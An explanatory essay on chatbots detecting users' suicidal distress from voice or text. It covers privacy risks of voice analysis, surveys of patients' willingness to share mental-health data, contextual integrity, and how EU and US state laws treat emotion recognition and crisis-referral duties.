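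Optional safety features help only the people who find and accept them. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setting up the trusted-contact feature may be difficult for someone in crisis. If a system offered voice when it might help, users wouldn't have to search through menus, but those with the most to hide could still decline.

How long OpenAI keeps a recording depends on the feature. OpenAI says ChatGPT's record mode deletes the audio once it has a transcript. Under its *Voice Dictation* rules, OpenAI keeps the audio of a dictated message for as long as the chat remains in the user's history.

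A system could delete the recording and keep only a few labels or a risk score. But *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) found that a profile of traits inferred from a voice still puts the speaker's privacy at risk, even when some traits are wrong. Very few people match the whole profile, even though thousands may share an accent or an age range. Deleting the recording also removes the evidence a user would need to challenge a mistaken score.

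Altering a speaker's voice protects them less than it may seem to. Researchers often test this protection by measuring how well a speaker-recognition program still works on average. *VoxGuard* (2025) found that programs with similar averages can differ in performance by orders of magnitude when false matches have to be very rare, so researchers who rely on the average can miss a serious risk. Simple attacks also recovered speakers' gender and accent. Even when the voice is perfectly disguised, the speaker may say a phone number or home address, which *VoiceMask* (2017) notes can easily identify them.

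In Cui and colleagues' study, altering adolescents' voices lowered the accuracy of suicide-risk detection by only about two percentage points. A company could therefore hide part of a user's identity and still make most of the same inferences about their state. *Emotionless* instead proposes a filter that removes emotion from speech before it reaches the company. This would hide the user's mood but also remove much of what a distress detector needs.

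### Why processing on the phone is not enough

Processing a recording on the phone keeps it from the company, but doesn't limit how the result is used. Suppose a phone analyses its owner's voice without sending any data and classifies her as suicidal. If it then displays a helpline number while her partner is looking at the screen, he learns something she had not chosen to tell him. An app on the phone could also use the result to choose advertisements that exploit her low mood.

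Some versions of Meta's patented system would process everything on the device. The Hacker News (2026) therefore argues that storage is not the main difference between this system and Amazon's Halo, which read mood from the voice alone. Meta's system would also use data from the wearer's eyes and phone.

IFOW's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025) warns that emotion-reading systems can still misread people. Those mistakes are no less harmful when the processing happens on the user's device. If a phone misclassifies a hoarse voice as despair, its chatbot could become guarded for the rest of the evening, and the user might never learn why. People who know that their phone monitors their voice for sadness may also start to sound cheerful around it.

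The harm would be much smaller if only the owner could see the result and turn the analysis off at any time. The phone would then work like a blood-pressure monitor that someone chooses to use at home. But the phone could only suggest that she get help. For anyone else to act on the result, it would have to leave the phone, and she would lose control of it.

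## What users accept and what the law allows

Once a result leaves the phone, the user has to trust whoever receives it. In *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals’ Perspectives*, Nicholas, Shilton and colleagues (2019) asked 211 adults about apps that would send data from their phone to their doctor, electronic health record or family. The answers ranged from "I would not use any app that gave these data" to wanting such an app. The researchers counted people as comfortable if they wanted the app or chose "It wouldn't matter to me."

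| Data | Comfortable with doctor | With health record | With family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 89% | 87% | 64% |
| Mood | 82% | 72% | 51% |
| Messages and calls (numbers only) | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Location | 58% | 50% | 46% |

Four in five participants were comfortable with a doctor seeing their mood, but only half were comfortable with their family seeing it. A chatbot that alerts a relative would therefore be contacting the less accepted of the two. These figures are probably too high for the general public, because everyone in the sample had already joined a paid study that tracked their phone. The study also excluded people who reported suicidal thoughts.

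Patients who had not signed up for tracking were more reluctant. *Patient Willingness to Consent to Mobile Phone Data Collection* (Di Matteo, Fine and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 82 people at a Toronto clinic for mood and anxiety disorders. Of these, 41% said they would install an app to help their doctor diagnose or treat them, and another 43% said maybe. Far fewer agreed to the most revealing permissions. Only 20% would let the app "read the contents of your text messages to look for keywords", and 19% would allow unrestricted software analysis of sound from the microphone. More would share their location (35%) or let the app record when the screen went on and off (46%).

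These patients disliked having the app read their messages about as much as having a microphone on, even though the app would have shared only keywords such as "tired" or "depressed". But the question was about messages to other people. Someone who types to a chatbot already expects it to read the words, so the 20% may understate how many people would let it check for distress.

Patients are more willing to share when the request comes from someone they know and has a clear reason. Rieger, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatry Outpatients’ Willingness to Share Social Media Posts and Smartphone Data*, surveyed 238 patients at a US clinic. Among those who used social media and were in talk therapy, 74% said they would show their posts to a therapist who was worried about them. About a quarter of these willing patients wanted to pick which posts to show, and a fifth would show only public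 ones. Of the patients with a working smartphone, 41% to 61% would share phone data with a researcher, depending on the type of data.

### How purpose changes the answer

In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi varied only the purpose in their question. In 2021 they surveyed 300 people chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how comfortable they would be with their employer or healthcare provider "using a computer program to automatically detect your emotional states". They were told to assume that they had consented, that nobody else would get the information, and that the employer or provider would keep it indefinitely.

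Comfort averaged 32.5 at work and 49.7 in health care. Combining these averages with the study's estimated effect of each purpose gives the following approximate scores:

| Purpose | Employer | Healthcare provider |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring whether people are at risk of harming others | 38 | 52 |
| Inferring whether people are at risk of harming themselves | 34 | 52 |
| General insights into wellbeing | 31 | 52 |
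| Alerting the employer or provider when someone may need support | 32 | 48 |
| Inferring each person's mental health | 28 | 47 |
| Developing a program, such as a chatbot, that can give therapy | 33 | 44 |

People were more comfortable with an employer's inferences when the purpose was to prevent harm, but still less comfortable than with a healthcare provider's inferences for any purpose. In health care, detecting a risk of self-harm was no more acceptable than gathering general insights. Many of the descriptions implied a benefit, so neutral wording might have produced lower scores.

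Comfort also varied widely between individuals, and was much higher among people who trusted the organisation with sensitive information. Averages were almost the same in a second sample of 385 people, who each had a mental illness, belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, or were of a minority gender. But in that sample, transgender and non-binary people were about 15 points less comfortable in health care than men, after adjustment for other differences. An average can therefore hide strong objections from people who have more to fear from a mistake or a disclosure.

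Participants in the study were slightly more comfortable with analysis of "what you say (either verbally or written/typed) and how you say it" than with analysis of their facial expressions. The difference was 2.7 points at work and 4.1 in health care. The question combined typed words with tone of voice, so the results can't show whether people would rather have a chatbot read their messages than listen to their voices.

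A later survey asked nearly 600 people in the United States about 11 settings, including border control, cars and children's toys. According to UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025), comfort was low in all of them, and health care was again the most acceptable.

People have both hopes and fears about using such systems to detect danger. *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Some hoped the technology would identify people who might harm themselves, while some feared it would wrongly identify them and make their wellbeing worse. *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, also drew on answers from 395 adults. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves, and some expected to perform the right emotions at work or to quit.

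### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains much of this pattern. In her theory, privacy depends on whether the flow of information fits the norms of the setting, and information doesn't have to be secret to be private. The norms cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared.

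If a patient tells her doctor that she has thought about suicide, the doctor can usually discuss this with a colleague who is also treating her. Telling her employer would be a violation because the recipient is different, even though the patient, the sender and the information are the same. The theory also explains why people might object to an accurate inference. A program that infers a patient's mood from her voice takes away her choice about whether to share it.

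Roemmich and Andalibi argue that the theory should include purpose as a sixth element. Their results support this, since comfort changed with the purpose even when the recipient and terms stayed the same. They also object that established norms can neglect the needs of people with less power.

The theory is also hard to apply to chatbots because they have no settled norms. A user may treat one as a diary, a friend, a therapist or a search engine. Many people expect a therapist to break confidence if a life is in danger, but they expect a diary to stay private. Two users who type the same sentence could therefore disagree about whether an alert to their family was a rescue or a betrayal. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature partly avoids this problem because the user chooses the recipient and accepts the terms in advance.

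None of these surveys included a question about a chatbot alerting a friend, a parent or the police. The closest question was about alerting an employer or healthcare provider, and people may feel very differently about a friend they have chosen.

### What people say and what they do

What people say in surveys about sharing data is an unreliable guide to what they will do, because someone who refuses one arrangement may accept a similar one. All the participants in the study by Nicholas and colleagues had joined research that collected their location, yet 42% were not comfortable with an app giving that information to their doctor. These positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, since the participants were dealing with researchers for a limited time and were paid.

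The opposite error is also likely, because a patient who says she would share her posts with a worried therapist hasn't yet had to show the therapist a particular post. Bad news can also reduce willingness. In the survey by Rieger and colleagues, 30% of patients with a working smartphone said the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company misused Facebook users' data, had made them more hesitant about researchers collecting data from their phones.

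Agreeing to an app's terms is also weak evidence of real acceptance, especially when the disclosure is as long as Crisis Text Line's, which ran to 50 paragraphs. A company could measure behaviour by offering a feature to randomly chosen users, explaining it plainly, and recording how many turn it on and how many keep it on.

### Emotion recognition under EU law

The European Union's AI Act treats typed words differently from most other signals. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

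Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the Act's prohibition on emotion recognition doesn't cover inferring emotion from written text, because this doesn't use biometric data, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Freshfields, a law firm, lists facial expressions and keystroke patterns among the biometric inputs. The definition of emotion recognition therefore covers a chatbot that infers despair from a slow typing rhythm or a shaking voice, but not one that infers it from the sentence "I can't go on".

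Voice assistants make the distinction between words and tone harder to apply. A system that transcribes speech and passes on only the text arguably uses only words. An audio language model receives words and tone together, so its developer may be unable to show which of them led it to conclude that a user was upset.

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Freshfields notes that the guidelines extend this ban to inferring intentions. CMS gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban doesn't cover a consumer chatbot used at home, even if it listens to the user's voice.

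The Commission's guidelines interpret the medical exception narrowly. For example, they exclude systems that detect burnout or depression at work or in school, so the exception probably wouldn't allow a school to listen for signs of suicide risk. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could decide otherwise.

What counts as an "emotion" is also uncertain. The ban doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, or simply detecting that someone is frowning or whispering. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that pain and fatigue can produce expressions that look like emotions, and that the guidelines don't distinguish emotion from mood. A developer could describe the same voice tool as measuring tiredness, low mood or depression, and the label might affect which rules apply.

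Outside the banned settings, companies can use emotion recognition if they meet other duties. Article 50 requires whoever deploys such a system to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some lawful uses in fighting crime. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings requirements such as risk management and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed some of these duties.

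| Rule | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and schools | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems of this type | December 2, 2027 |

The ban's date comes from Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment did not change the general start date for Article 50. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for high-risk systems.

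### When an inference becomes health data

Some EU law still applies to typed words. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the AI Act doesn't prohibit may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal someone's physical or mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a protected fact only indirectly. The case was about publishing the name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a program's note that a user is probably suicidal is likely to count as health data, whether it is based on messages or a recording.

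A company needs a specific legal ground to process such data, and the most obvious is explicit consent. The GDPR also allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. That exception would fit an unconscious patient better than a user typing coherently about wanting to die. A company that waits for an emergency before asking permission may therefore have no clear legal ground for acting.

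### Privacy and crisis duties in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors but usually not consumer chatbots. State laws cover some of what federal law leaves out.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, and people can sue over violations. The act expressly excludes writing samples, so it too regulates text less strictly. A tool that measured only the pitch of a voice might also fall outside the act if it created nothing that could identify the speaker.

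Washington's My Health My Data Act covers information about a person's mental health that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A suicide-risk score based on typed words could therefore be covered as fully as one based on a recording. The company needs consent unless the data are necessary for a service the person has asked for.

Illinois also passed a law in 2025 that bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental states, with no exception for text. A therapist there can't use AI to check a client's messages for signs of despair, but a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't offer therapy may check its users' messages for them.

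Other laws require companies to look for such signs. California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal content, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws that apply from January 1, 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 but names only eleven.

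From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a higher count could result from more users in danger, better detection, or more false alarms.

A referral is only a minimum response. ChatGPT had already given Sophie Rottenberg one.

### Where the duties and the restrictions collide

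The wording of the chatbot laws reduces but does not remove the conflict between noticing distress and protecting privacy, because the duty to refer depends on what the user expresses. An operator can meet that duty by reading messages the chatbot already has to process, without adding a microphone or camera.

What counts as expressing suicidal thoughts is less clear. "I want to kill myself" clearly does, but "It's fine, it will be over soon" may not. A voice assistant user who sobs while saying that everything is fine has arguably expressed distress but stated no suicidal thought. If courts interpreted the duty broadly, operators might feel pressure to analyse tone as well as words, even though tone analysis has a high rate of false alarms.

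From 2027, companion chatbots in Washington will have to respond to suicidal statements, and a record of that response may be protected health data. An operator could argue that it needs the record to provide a service the user requested, since the state won't let it run the service without a crisis protocol. That argument is stronger for showing a helpline number during the chat than for keeping a risk score for six months.

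For a company with users in both Europe and the United States, the contrast is sharper in schools and workplaces. A European employer could offer staff a text chatbot that responds to despair in their messages, but adding software that detects despair in their voices would probably break the AI Act's ban unless the medical exception applied.

### Whether text deserves lighter rules

One argument for regulating text more lightly than voice or video is that people can reread and delete a sentence before sending it, but can't edit a tremor out of their voice while speaking. A chatbot must also read a message to answer it, so checking the same words for danger doesn't require collecting more data. A microphone or camera records people nearby and can identify the user, and the evidence linking facial expressions to feelings is weak. Strict limits on reading text could also stop a chatbot from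 responding when somebody plainly asks for help.

The argument against basing the law on the type of input is that the harm comes from how the inference is used. An employer who learns that a worker is depressed can pass her over for promotion whether the evidence came from her e-mails or her voice. Chowdhary et al. (2025) reviewed privacy research on emotion AI and found that most papers treated the input data as sensitive, but very few recognised that the inferred emotions were sensitive too. A law that depends on the type of input also overlooks the sensitivity of what is inferred.

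Text can also be more revealing than voice. Rottenberg confided in a chatbot but not in her family, and language models are good at judging feelings from written stories. If typed words are the better evidence, a lighter rule for text leaves the more revealing channel with less protection. The Toronto patients seem to have felt this, since they were as unwilling to share the contents of their messages as to leave a microphone on.

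Both cases are persuasive because they concern different uses. The arguments for lighter rules are strongest when a chatbot reads a message to answer its writer, and weak when an employer scans messages between staff, who didn't send them to the employer and may not know about the scan. Contextual integrity would distinguish these uses by recipient and purpose, while the AI Act's definition depends on the type of signal. The Act may still regulate the employer's scan as a high-risk system for monitoring workers, but the duties for such systems won't apply until December 2027 and would not ban the practice.
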